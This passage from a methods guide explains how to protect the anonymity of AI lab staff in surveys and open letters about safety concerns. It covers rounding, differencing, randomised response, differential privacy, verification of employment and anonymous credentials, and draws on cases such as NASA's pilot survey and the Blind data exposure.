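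Random rounding avoids this failure. The researcher randomly rounds each count up or down to a multiple of 5, with the nearer multiple more likely. A count of 3 becomes 5 with probability 3/5 and 0 with probability 2/5. A published 5 can stand for anything from 1 to 9, so a reader who saw a 5 for the smallest team would know only that at least one member had said yes. The rounded figures often don't add up to the rounded total, and the Federal Committee warns that "it looks as if the agency cannot add".

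Controlled rounding solves this by choosing rounded counts that add up. A reader who knows the method can infer nothing about the smallest team from the last row of the table, but one who overlooks it will think that nobody on that team held back a concern, when everybody did. The researcher must explain the rounding next to the table and should not discuss differences between teams that the rounding may have created. Adding random noise to each count raises similar problems of interpretation.

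### When everyone gives the same answer

Large groups are also exposed if all their members give the same answer, as in Sweeney's invented patient table. If all 18 people on the largest team had said yes, their result would pass a threshold of 10 and satisfy *k*-anonymity but still reveal every member's answer.

A rule called l-diversity deals with this case. In its simplest form, it requires every group of people who share the same indirect identifiers to contain at least *l* different answers to the sensitive question. A yes/no question allows only two answers, so *l* can be at most 2 and the rule only forbids unanimous groups. If 17 of the 18 had said yes, the table would pass, but the one person who had said no would know everyone else's answer, and a manager who guessed "yes" for any member would nearly always be right. Stricter versions of the rule limit the share of the group that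 may give the most common answer.

US schools have published results with both weaknesses. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Statistical Methods for Protecting Personally Identifiable Information in Aggregate Reporting* (2010) gives the example of a school report with a minimum group size of 5. All seven pupils with an individual education plan scored below "proficient" in mathematics, so classmates who know which pupils have a plan also know that those pupils fell short. Nine of the ten Hispanic pupils also scored below that level, and because parents receive their own child's result, the parents of the tenth pupil know that the other nine did.

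The Center recommends a minimum group size of 10 pupils and vaguer figures at the extremes. For a group of 10 to 20, it would report any share above 80% as more than 80%. A team of 18 in which everyone said yes would then look the same as one in which 15 people did. For shares in the middle, it recommends ranges such as 21–29%, without the size of the group. These ranges would protect a lab team less well, because colleagues know the team's size. For the team of 12, if everyone answered, 3 is the only count that falls between 21% and 29%.

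Researchers should apply whatever rule they choose equally to harmless and embarrassing answers. If a study publishes a team's figure when everyone denies holding back concerns but withholds it when everyone admits to doing so, readers who notice the pattern can infer what a missing figure means.

### Comparing one survey with the next

Tables that are safe to publish separately can reveal a person's answer when a reader compares them, which statisticians call disclosure by differencing. Suppose 16 of a lab's 40 staff say in a survey that they held back a concern. When the researcher repeats the survey six months later, one person has left, nobody has joined, and the count is 15 of 39. If nobody else changed their answer, the person who left must have said yes. If the count had stayed at 16, that person must have said no. This can happen even though both surveys meet a minimum group size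 of 10, or even 30.

A reader cannot be certain that the leaver said yes, because the leaver may have said no while a colleague switched from yes to no. But a manager who already suspected the leaver may treat the drop in yes answers as confirmation. The inference is stronger if the researcher publishes figures for each team, because only the leaver's few teammates could otherwise have caused the drop.

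The same thing can happen within one survey. Slides by Safe Researcher Training (2025) show a table of 150 people by age and social class, followed by the same table without diabetics. In one group of people aged 65 and over, the count drops from 11 to 10, so one of them has diabetes. According to the slides, differencing has "no theoretical solution", but higher thresholds are a makeshift one. A lab study would make this mistake if it reported that 16 of 40 safety staff held back a concern and then, in a footnote, that 15 of 38 did so "excluding the two team leads".

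The Government Analysis Function recommends keeping a log of released tables so that statisticians can check new ones against it. It also lists protection against differencing as an advantage of rounding. Rounding to the nearest 5 hides a fall from 16 to 15, since both become 15, but a fall from 18 to 17 would appear as a fall from 20 to 15. A reader who assumed nobody else had changed their answer would again know what the leaver had said. It is safer to wait until several people have joined and left before publishing a second set of figures. Waiting delays the evidence, and a study of how staff reacted to a particular incident may lose the comparison it needed.

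### The thresholds that staff surveys use

The US Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey asks government staff about their managers and working conditions. The Office of Personnel Management runs it and sends agencies results for work units, not individuals. NIH's *How the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) Stays Confidential* (2019), a leaflet for staff of the National Institutes of Health, uses units of 10 as an example. It says the answers never pass through the agency's servers, which protects staff from an employer who might look at the raw data.

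In 2023 the survey drew 625,568 complete responses. The technical report by OPM (2023) lists the number of responses from three very small agencies only as "<10" and omits their response rates. Readers can't work out the exact counts by subtraction. Subtracting the other agencies' responses from the government total leaves 18 for the three together, so each could have had anywhere from zero to nine. OPM's help desk still received questions about confidentiality, particularly from members of small subgroups.

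During the survey, OPM also gave agency leaders hourly updates on response rates within their organisations so that they could encourage staff to take part. At a lab, a manager who saw two responses from a team of three would know that one person had not answered, and might guess who. A researcher should give the lab only an overall response rate, and only after the survey closes.

After OPM cancelled the 2025 survey, the non-profit Partnership for Public Service ran its own, which 11,083 employees answered. The Partnership published no separate results for agencies with fewer than 30 responses, "in order to protect respondents", according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. With that minimum, the example lab's researcher could publish only the total.

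Commercial platforms set lower minimums because their customers want results for each manager. Gallup's default is 4 responses, according to its *Are there times when I won't receive a report*. Microsoft's Viva Glint normally requires 5 for scores because, Microsoft says, a person's identity is easier to guess when only a few people have answered. Microsoft's *Understand Viva Glint confidentiality and suppression in reports* also describes a form of complementary suppression, in which the software hides an additional team if the teams below the minimum have fewer than two respondents between them.

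This second rule would not protect the example lab. The smallest team has three respondents, so the software would hide only that team's score. A manager who could see the overall score, the other teams' scores and the number of respondents could work out the hidden score by subtraction. The rule protects a single respondent, but not a team of three who all gave the same answer.

Employers can also change the thresholds. Microsoft's *Manage Viva Glint confidentiality thresholds* explains that administrators can lower the minimum for scores to 3, and that a change to the general setting also affects surveys that have already closed. An employee may therefore answer under one threshold and have their team's result reported under another, unless the administrator had already set a separate threshold for that survey. Some surveys have no minimum. On the platform 15Five, account administrators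 can read individual answers to exit surveys, though engagement surveys report only group results.

An outside researcher can protect staff better by keeping the answers away from the employer and stating the threshold in the invitation. For a question as sensitive as this one, 10 people per group is a sensible minimum, but the researcher still has to calculate the bounds and check for near-unanimous groups. Collecting less detail also helps. If the questionnaire offers only "a team of more than 15" and "a smaller team", the researcher never holds the detail that would expose the team of three.

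### Free-text comments

Surveys often end with an open question, and the answers can be the most useful part. A threshold on counts gives these answers little protection, because what a comment says can identify its writer no matter how many colleagues took part. In a team of 18, the comment "I raised this when we moved the evaluation to Zurich" may identify one person.

Microsoft's default minimum for showing comments is 10 respondents, twice its minimum for scores. This counts everyone who answered the survey, including people who left no comment. In Microsoft's example, a manager with 13 respondents can therefore read the four comments they left. The software requires 20 respondents before it shows comments filtered by how people answered another question, because the reader learns something about every commenter from a filter such as "people who are unhappy here". UC Davis' *Survey Confidentiality*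 describes a staff survey that also counts respondents rather than comments.

To reduce the risk, researchers should publish comments without attaching a team, job level or survey answer to them. They can often report how many people raised a problem instead of printing the comments, provided this count also passes the threshold. Participants should see a warning beside the comment box that colleagues may recognise a story or a turn of phrase. Some will then write less, and the researchers will lose details that might have explained the figures.

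### NASA's survey of pilots

Confidentiality can also become a reason to publish nothing. Between April 2001 and December 2004, NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS) conducted more than 24,000 telephone interviews with pilots about safety incidents. NASA ended the project without publishing the results or fully analysing them. SpaceNews reported that when the Associated Press requested the raw data, NASA refused, mainly citing the risk that release might compromise the pilots' anonymity. According to Claims Journal (2008), NASA also feared that the results could alarm the public and hurt airline profits.

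The second reason made the first hard to believe. Individual interview records might well have identified pilots, but national totals from thousands of interviews were very unlikely to. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, NASA's administrator promised at a congressional hearing in October 2007 to release the data, and the agency posted a redacted version on 31 December. It ran to more than 16,000 pages, which SpaceNews called hard to decipher. Bart Gordon, who chaired the House science committee, complained of heavy redaction and "not much usefulness", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA releases partial results of pilot survey*.

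Jon Krosnick, who had helped to design the survey, argued that the redactions made a proper analysis impossible. A pilot and a co-pilot might both report the same bird strike, so analysts had to correct for double counting. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2008), they needed details that NASA had removed, including the day and month of each interview, whether the pilot was recalling the past 30 or 90 days, and the size of the fleet. NASA had some reason to remove these details, since an airline might have identified a pilot by matching an incident, a date and a fleet size to its own records.

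The survey had other problems besides redaction. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) found that it over-represented wide-body aircraft and under-represented small ones, and that the team should have investigated the resulting bias. SpaceNews reported that the Council also found many questions vague or badly worded. Congress's Government Accountability Office was more positive, calling the project "a successful proof of concept", but it concluded that the survey of airline pilots should not be restarted without revision.

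*NASA Air Safety Update* (Cowing, 2009) quotes GAO as sharing NASA's concern for the pilots' confidentiality but pointing out that other agencies had found ways to release sensitive data to suitable researchers. A study of lab staff could publish coarse tables for everyone and let a few vetted researchers check the full answers under a confidentiality agreement. They could confirm the finding about the smallest team's silence without publishing it, though each additional person with access might leak the data. The researcher should also commit, before the survey begins, to publishing the overall totals whatever they show. A lab that helped to arrange the survey could not then cite its employees' privacy to justify withholding an embarrassing result.

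## Adding randomness to answers and totals

Hiding and merging figures leaves the remaining ones exact. A researcher can instead randomise each participant's answer, so that even the researcher cannot be sure of anyone's true answer. Another option is to add random noise to the totals, which leaves the researcher with the true answers but makes it hard for readers to work them out.

### Randomised response

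*Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed the first method for questions that people tend to evade in interviews. The participant gets a spinner that points to "I have held back a safety concern" with probability *p*, and to "I have not" with probability 1 − *p*. They spin it out of the interviewer's sight and say only whether the statement it points to is true of them. A "yes" may come from someone who held back a concern and got the first statement, or from someone who didn't and got the second.

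The researcher can still estimate the share of the group who held back a concern. Call the true share π and the expected share of yes answers λ. Then λ = π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*), and solving for π gives the estimate

π̂ = (λ̂ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

where λ̂ is the share who actually said yes and π̂ is the estimate of π. The formula fails at *p* = 0.5, because the answers then carry no information.

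In the example lab, 16 of the 40 safety staff held back a concern, so π is 0.4. With *p* = 0.75, the researcher should expect 45% of the staff, or 18 people, to say yes, and (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.5 gives the correct 40%. But the spinners will usually produce a number other than 18, and each extra yes raises the estimate by five percentage points, or two people.

The variance of the estimate for *n* participants has two parts:

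Var(π̂) = π(1 − π)/*n* + *p*(1 − *p*) / [*n*(2*p* − 1)²]

The first part comes from the luck of who is in the sample, and disappears if everyone in the group answers. The second comes from the spinner and remains even then. For 40 people and *p* = 0.75, it is 0.75/40, which gives a standard error of about 14 percentage points. If all 40 people in a group answer truthfully, a plain count has no sampling error, but the randomised estimate has a 95% range of roughly 13% to 67%, which is too wide to be informative. In the team of three, the only estimates the formula can produce are −50%, 17%, 83% and 150%.

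A value of *p* closer to 1 reduces the error but also the protection. The table assumes that everyone in the group answers and that 40% of them held back a concern.

| *p* | Standard error with 40 people | Chance that a person who said yes held back a concern | People needed for a standard error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 39 points | 50% | 2,400 |
| 0.75 | 14 points | 67% | 300 |
| 0.9 | 6 points | 86% | 57 |

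At *p* = 0.9 the method almost works for the example lab, but a manager who obtained the answers and took each yes as true would be correct for six out of seven people who said yes. At *p* = 0.75 the researcher needs 300 people, or about 400 if they are a random sample from a much larger workforce. Warner compares that with the 100 people needed for a direct question that everyone answers truthfully. A survey across several labs might reach enough people.

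Warner argued that the noise is worth accepting because people lie when asked directly, and a larger sample does not correct for lies. At the example lab, the spinner's typical error is between five and six people, so a direct count would be closer to the truth unless at least six of the 16 denied having held back a concern. With 1,000 participants, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, and randomised response would be more accurate if lies shifted the direct result by as little as three points. Both comparisons assume that everyone follows the spinner.

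### List experiments

A list experiment hides the sensitive answer in a count. The researcher randomly divides participants into two groups and gives one group a list of harmless statements and the other the same list plus the sensitive statement. Participants say how many statements apply to them, but not which ones. The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of participants to whom the sensitive statement applies.

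*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) describes a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. The list's statements included seeing campaign posters and meeting a politician. The list gave a clearly higher estimate than a direct question did when the extra statement was that the person had voted for a party or politician because of a payment, but the two methods gave similar results when it was only that the person had received money.

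A list experiment is even noisier than the spinner, because only half the participants see the sensitive statement and the harmless ones add variation. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment would typically need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. Their formula and average values give a standard error of about 29 points for the example lab. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement on one of them, roughly halves the variance, but the standard error is still about 20 points.

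Colleagues can also undo some of the protection. If the harmless statements concern things a teammate can observe, such as working in London or having joined in the past year, the teammate can subtract them from the participant's count. A participant who reports that every statement applies also reveals that the sensitive one does.

Blair and colleagues compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and concluded that the bias from sensitive topics is usually below 10 percentage points. This weakens the general case for list experiments, because with 1,000 participants they give a better estimate than direct questions only when the bias exceeds 5.5 points. The finding is less reassuring for lab staff. Blair and colleagues expect bias when participants have in mind someone who could learn their answer, prefers a particular answer and could punish them for giving a different one.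 An employer fits that description better than most audiences for a political survey do.

Different groups may also misreport their views in opposite directions. Safety researchers might overstate their doubts about a lab because their peers expect them to have some, while managers might understate theirs. *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) used simulations to show that this biases the usual list estimates, most of all when the two groups differ in size.

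### Whether participants follow the instructions

To find out whether such methods produce honest answers, a researcher has to know the truth about each participant. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, used dice games to do this. They recruited 6,505 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and let them claim a $2 bonus for a correct prediction in the first game or for rolling a six in the second. They then asked participants whether they had reported the result honestly, either directly or by one of three randomised methods. They could use the laws of chance to calculate how many people had cheated in the first game, and they had a record of every roll in the second.

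None of the three methods beat the direct question overall. In the prediction game, about a quarter of participants cheated, and only 10% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly. A method that tells some people to say yes regardless of the truth did no better. In the other game, it produced a slightly negative estimate of cheating because some people who were told to say yes said no.

The third method, the crosswise model, pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether the participant's mother has her birthday in January or February. Participants say only whether their two answers are the same. The arithmetic is Warner's, with the share of birthdays in those months as *p*. This method got nearly 30% of the cheaters in the prediction game to admit it, but it also wrongly counted 11% of the honest players as cheats, and 12% in the other game. Höglinger and Jann suspect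 that confusion caused these errors. At that error rate, a survey asking 40 lab employees whether they had falsified a safety test would produce an estimate of four or five who had, even if none had.

Other evidence is more favourable. Höglinger and Jann cite a 2005 meta-analysis, mostly of face-to-face and paper surveys, which found that randomised response gave more valid results on average, though the results varied widely. Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, asked 1,946 university students about a traffic offence. The crosswise model gave a higher estimate than the direct question, and telling students to make themselves look good lowered only the direct one. But they had no record of who had committed the offence, and a higher estimate can come from confused answers as well as honest ones. The dice games are the stronger test of accuracy, though players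 risked a couple of dollars and lab staff may risk their careers. A researcher who uses the crosswise model should at least check that participants understand it, as Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2020) did in *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?*

### Letting the software change the answers

An employee who fears retaliation can give the safe answer even when the spinner calls for an incriminating one. If enough people do this, nearly every incriminating answer is sincere, and the people who give one are no longer protected. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, therefore left the randomising to the survey tool. In their telephone survey of 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer, the tool automatically recorded about two in ten answers as "yes" in some groups,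 and participants knew this.

After correction for the automatic answers, the share of workers reporting threatening behaviour by supervisors was 45% higher than the 9.9% found under direct questioning. Reports of sexual harassment rose by 271% and of physical harassment by 290%, both from rates below 2%. Boudreau and colleagues could not check individual reports either, but their participants only had to answer a plain question, so confusion over instructions is less likely to explain the increases. Leaving team names out of the records did not significantly increase reporting, though it still limits the damage if the data leak.

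The method is much more precise than the spinner, especially if the software changes a fixed number of answers instead of deciding by chance whether to change each one. At the example lab, it would pick eight of the 40 people at random and record a yes for each, giving about 21 recorded yeses in total on average. If *g* is the share of people picked, the estimate is (recorded share − *g*) / (1 − *g*). Its standard error is about 4 percentage points, compared with 14 for the spinner.

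The method protects people better when the behaviour is rare. If about 21 people were marked yes and 16 of them had really held back a concern, a manager who saw the records and assumed every yes was true would be correct for about three-quarters of them. If only two people had held back a concern, about ten would be marked yes and the manager would be correct for about one in five. The method therefore suits rare and serious conduct, such as falsifying a test, better than common habits like keeping quiet.

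Participants also have to trust that the software does what the researcher promises and that nobody keeps the original answers. Boudreau and colleagues think that an organisation can earn this trust over repeated surveys. For a single survey by strangers, they think randomised response may be preferable because participants control the noise themselves. Publishing the code would help with lab staff, many of whom could read it, but they could not verify that the survey ran the same code.

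### Differential privacy

Adding noise to a published total protects participants from readers but not from the researcher. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much noise is enough. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) describes it as a promise that taking part in a study will not affect a participant, whatever other information anyone has. More precisely, any published result must be almost as likely without that participant's data as with it.

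Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be two sets of answers that differ only in one person's data, and let *M* be the randomised procedure that turns answers into a published result. *M* satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 1, the probability can change by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, calls values up to 1 conservative, though many real systems use values between 1 and 20. Warner's spinner also satisfies differential privacy. At *p* = 0.75, a yes is three times as likely from someone who held back a concern as from someone who did not,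 so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

To protect a count, researchers usually add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls equally on both sides. With ε = 1, the height of the distribution falls by a factor of e each time the error grows by one person. Changing one participant's answer moves the true count by one, so it can change the probability of any published figure by at most a factor of e.

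The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε, or about 1.4 people at ε = 1, whatever the size of the group. This is tolerable for the whole lab, where the true total is 16 of 40 and the published figure would be between 13 and 19 95% of the time. In the smallest team, which has three members, 1.4 people is 47 percentage points. All three held back a concern, yet half the time the noisy figure would be above three, an impossible count for this team, and about one time in nine it would be below 1.5, which would suggest that most of the team had spoken up.

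The guarantee holds even against a colleague who knows every other answer. Suppose a manager knows 39 of the 40 answers and thinks the last person is equally likely to have said yes or no. An exact total would reveal the last answer by subtraction. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, the published total can raise the manager's confidence in either answer from 50% to at most 73%, which might still be enough for a manager inclined to act on suspicion.

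Differential privacy does not stop readers from drawing conclusions about a whole group. If all 18 members of the largest team had said yes, managers could still infer from a noisy count of 17 that nearly everyone on it had kept quiet. Dwork and Roth would not call this a breach, because leaving out any one person would hardly change the result, but the team members might consider it one. Adding noise to the published figures also does not protect staff if somebody steals the original answers.

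### How repeated questions use up the protection

Each published figure reveals a little about the participants, and the values of ε add up. In an example from Near and Darais, ten analyses of the same data at ε = 0.1 each bring the total to ε = 1. To stay within that total, a researcher who asked the 40 staff ten yes/no questions would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 14 people to each count. Using ε = 1 for every question would keep the counts readable but bring the total to 10, which guarantees only that the odds change by a factor of no more than about 22,000.

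The researcher should draw the noise for a figure once, publish the result and never recalculate it. A reader who obtained 100 noisy versions of the same total could average them and estimate the true count to within about 0.14 of a person. Dwork and Roth point out that under any method of protection, enough sufficiently accurate answers will reveal the individual data.

Noise helps with repeated surveys, where a fall from 16 of 40 to 15 of 39 can reveal how a departing employee answered. If each total has separate noise at ε = 1, the noise in the difference between them has a standard deviation of two people, so a fall of one reveals little about that employee's answer. Anyone who answered both surveys has a total privacy loss of ε = 2.

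### When noise is worth its cost

The next table gives the standard error in percentage points if everyone in the group answers, with *p* = 0.75 for the spinner and ε = 1 for the noisy total.

| Group size | Spinner | List experiment | Noisy total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | Too small | 47 |
| 10 | 27 | 61 | 14 |
| 40 | 14 | 29 | 3.5 |
| 300 | 5 | 11 | 0.5 |

Randomising answers makes sense only with several hundred participants, and mainly for a question that many people would answer falsely if asked directly. Unlike adding noise to the total, it ensures that no stored answer proves anything about the person who gave it. For a single lab's safety staff, having the software change answers automatically is a more practical way to get this protection, provided the conduct being asked about is rare and participants trust the researcher.

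A single total such as 16 of 40 usually needs no noise. Noise becomes useful when the researcher plans to repeat the survey or publish overlapping tables, and it can sometimes preserve a comparison that further merging would remove. In the example lab, there is a 40-point gap between the two larger teams and the two smaller ones. Adding noise at ε = 1 to both counts gives the gap a standard error of 15 points, so it would probably still be visible.

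For a team of three, no amount of noise gives both a useful figure and real protection. NIST warned in its 2025 announcement of the final guidelines that small groups stand out and may need more noise, but in a team this small even the standard amount obscures the result. The researcher should merge the team with others or publish nothing about it, because readers may quote a noisy figure as if it were a finding.

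## Confirming employment without keeping the name

The calculations for thresholds and noise assume that each answer comes from a different member of staff. An anonymous online survey can't guarantee this, because anyone with the link can fill it in, even several times. The researcher can ask participants to prove where they work, but most proofs contain a name, and a record of who passed the check is close to a list of who took part.

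### Impostors and duplicates

Suppose all 40 safety staff at the example lab answer through an open link, and ten outsiders who dislike the lab also answer and claim to have held back a safety concern. The share who held back a concern rises from 40% (16 of 40) to 52% (26 of 50). The distortion is worse for rare conduct. If two of the 40 staff had falsified a safety test, ten false confessions would raise the figure from 5% to 24%. A single employee who filled in the form ten extra times could have the same effect, and someone who wanted to make the lab look good could lower the figures.

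Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. An "AI worker" could be a safety researcher at OpenAI or someone who installs chatbots for online shops, so a reader needs to know how Movchan established where its respondents worked before applying that figure to frontier labs. The reader also needs to know whether each respondent answered only once.

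Some false answers may now come from software. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that found this was not yet happening. Some of its authors work for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and the study used people whose earlier answers Prolific had judged reliable. Sean Westwood, a political scientist whose own study had drawn attention to the problem, noted Prolific's financial stake and said that nobody outside the company could test its authenticity checker. Even if the finding is right, it offers little reassurance to a researcher who surveys lab staff through an open link, because that researcher has no record of participants' past answers and the subject gives some people a motive to interfere.

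### A survey that never asks for a name

AIWI invites staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer an anonymous survey about raising concerns. The core part takes five minutes, with an optional ten-minute extension. AIWI asks what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels staff can use. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey. It runs on LimeSurvey, and anyone who opens the page on a work device can scan a code to continue on a personal one.

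Participants can skip every question, including the one about their employer. This protects people at the smaller labs most, but it also gives AIWI less to check and makes it harder to tell whether a problem is widespread or confined to one company. AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies, so missing employer names matter less to it than to a researcher who wants to know which lab ignores warnings. Not ranking companies also removes one reason for staff to exaggerate.

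People who want further contact can leave their details, which AIWI stores separately from their answers. This protects their anonymity only if nothing links the two files, such as timestamps or entries in the same order.

To detect impostors, AIWI first looks at how people reached the survey, using "verified entry points" to get a first impression of whether someone really works at a lab. Presumably it distributes different links through different channels and trusts an answer more if it arrives through a link shared only with staff. But staff can forward a link, and the organiser can also use it to tell which group a participant belongs to. A link shared with 100 employees leaves an anonymity set of about 100, while a personal link identifies the participant as surely as a name would.

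The survey also includes questions about trivial details that only someone working at these companies should know. The questions will stop a casual impostor but not a former employee or an outsider with a friend at the lab, and an AI agent may find some of the answers online. If the correct answer differs between companies, it also reveals the employer of a participant who chose not to name one.

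Finally, AIWI monitors how people complete the survey, looks for inconsistent navigation and removes conflicting answers that suggest bad faith. Someone who finishes a ten-minute questionnaire in forty seconds probably hasn't read it. Contradictions are harder to interpret, because a frightened employee may give a vague role or a false start date for protection but tell the truth about everything else. Removing such answers may exclude the employees with the most to fear. Publishing the number of answers removed, and the main results with and without them, would help.

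AIWI also contradicts itself on the survey page, where it promises "no metadata collection" but says further down that it monitors metadata on survey completion. It may mean that it looks only at timings, since it also promises not to collect network addresses or cookies. Timings could still expose a participant, because an employer could compare the time of an answer with network logs showing when a work computer opened the survey. Participants need an exact list of what the organiser records and when it deletes each item.

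The advice on booking an interview has a similar weakness. AIWI suggests using an email alias, for example by adding "+survey" to the username of a Google or Proton address. Mail sent to the alias reaches the usual inbox, but anyone who sees the alias can delete the suffix and read the original address, which often contains the person's full name. AIWI also suggests Apple's Hide My Email, which creates a random address and does hide the original from the recipient.

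AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026. Until it does, outsiders cannot judge how many impostors the checks caught.

### Checking names and then deleting them

Organisers of open letters usually need stronger proof, because readers will discount anonymous signatures that nobody has checked. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging their companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signatures soon after the letter appeared, about half of them anonymous. By 10 March there were nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

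Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the organisers said they had no ties to any AI company and that they verified signatures. They accepted a work email address or a document as proof of employment, had one reviewer handle the checks, and set a 24-hour limit for deleting the data. They also disclosed that they had made errors.

Using one reviewer keeps the names from everyone else, but then nobody can catch that person's mistakes. Deleting the records quickly should leave nothing to steal or obtain by court order a week later, but it also prevents the organisers from re-examining a doubtful signature or noticing that someone who signed anonymously has signed again.

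Organisers can block most repeat signatures without keeping names by storing a fingerprint of each email address, a string of characters that is always the same for the same address and can't be directly turned back into it. Anyone with a staff list could compute a plain fingerprint of every employee's address and look for matches, so the organisers need to mix in a secret key and destroy it when signing closes. Until then, whoever holds the key can still test whether a particular person signed, but afterwards nobody can match the stored fingerprints to addresses.

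An email check has another drawback, since a confirmation message to a work address passes through the employer's mail system. Showing a document avoids this, but a payslip or contract reveals far more to the reviewer than where someone works.

### Anonymous signatures with an employer's name

"Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI development, asked the US government for help and made no demands of the labs. A copy of the signatory list on GitHub (akrolsmir, 2026) showed 1,134 signatories on 28 July. It gave an employer for each of the 267 who were anonymous.

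Nearly a quarter of the July signatories withheld their names, compared with about half for the February letter. The difference may reflect who else signed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the July signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so most employees could sign without opposing their own leaders. The February letter put pressure on management. Even with leaders' backing in July, 267 people preferred not to give their names.

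An employer's name reveals little about an anonymous signatory at a company with thousands of staff. In akrolsmir's copy, 1,116 signatures came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta together, and 18 came from all other companies. At a small company, the employer's name can come close to identifying someone, and more so as more colleagues sign by name. Suppose a start-up has 20 employees, of whom 14 sign by name and one signs anonymously. The anonymous signatory must be one of the remaining six, and each of the five who didn't sign can rule themselves out, which leaves them with five candidates.

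Organisers could replace the label with "another AI company" wherever too few employees remain unnamed, counting the company's staff minus its named signatories. That number may be small even when many people from the company have signed. Readers would lose very little, since a letter like this gets its influence from signatories at the large labs.

Readers of a long list of names may also ask who is missing. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, remarked that Anthropic was "notably absent" from a different open letter, on open-weight models, and the company published its own position three days after that letter. An employee cannot explain an absence as easily. At Anthropic, 533 people had signed by 28 July and about 5,300 people worked there two months later, so readers can infer almost nothing from one missing name. In a team of 18 where 17 have signed by name, colleagues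 will wonder about the last person. They may conclude that this person disagrees with the statement or signed anonymously, even if the person was just on holiday.

The list also grew quickly. The statement's site, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), showed 1,171 signatures on 29 July, and Willison reported 1,324 a few days later. Anyone with two copies can see which entries are new, so an anonymous entry that appears alone one day is easier to connect with a conversation at work the day before. Organisers can avoid this by adding anonymous signatures in batches or by publishing only a total for each large company. If a signatory later asks them to remove a name, they cannot remove it from copies that other people have saved.

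### The data exposed at Blind

Promises to delete names can fail through carelessness. Blind is an app where employees discuss their companies anonymously after confirming a work email address. In December 2018 a security researcher found that Blind had left user data on an unprotected server, and a journalist alerted the company. Gizmodo's *Blind Says Security Lapse That Exposed User Data Was ‘Our Mistake’* reports that the data included readable corporate email addresses and passwords scrambled by an obsolete method. The journalist unscrambled several passwords.

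Blind said it did not normally keep readable email addresses in its database and could not identify users even with full access to its servers. But it had copied data into a test environment while improving a troubleshooting program, and failed to delete or encrypt the copy as it normally would. It estimated that this affected about 10% of its users, those who had logged in or created a profile between 1 November and 19 December. Blind deleted the data once it learned of the mistake. At the time of the report, it had found no malicious use but was still checking who had seen the data.

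So the main database may have been as safe as Blind claimed, but one in ten users was still exposed. A research team that deletes names from its spreadsheet within a day can likewise leave them in a backup, an error log, the reviewer's inbox or the form provider's own copy. Before promising deletion, the team should send a test entry through the whole process and look for every place it ends up.

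### Anonymous credentials

Cryptographers have developed ways to check someone's employment without the survey organiser ever receiving their name. An anonymous credential is a digital certificate of facts about its holder that lets the holder prove one fact without revealing the others. *Authentication Without Identification using Anonymous Credential System* (2009) compares the problem to showing a driving licence in a bar, where the bartender needs to know only whether the customer is old enough but also sees their name and address.

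For a survey of lab staff, the process would work like this:

1. An issuer that both sides trust checks that a person works at the lab and signs a certificate for them, with an expiry date. The certificate is tied to a secret number that never leaves the person's device.
2. When the person opens the survey, their device produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the recipient that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is that the person holds a valid certificate from this issuer for this lab and knows the secret number that belongs to it. The organiser can check the proof but sees neither the certificate nor the number.
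3. The device also calculates a tag from the secret number and the survey's own identifier, and proves that it did so correctly. The same person always gets the same tag in the same survey, so the software can reject a second answer.

If *s* is the secret number and *q* identifies the survey, the tag is *F*(*s*, *q*), where *F* is a function that nobody can run backwards to find *s*. Each survey has a different *q* and so produces a different tag, which means an organiser can't link one person's answers across surveys. This keeps details about a participant from slowly accumulating, as they could with a fixed participant number. But it also prevents a researcher from finding out whether the same people changed their minds after an incident.

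*PrePaMS* (2024) describes *ANONIZE*, a survey system that lets an organiser invite particular people and accept answers only from them, without learning which of them answered. This would suit the example lab well. If the researcher invites all 40 safety staff, the invitation list is no secret and each answer has an anonymity set of 40, though the answer's content may let readers narrow that set.

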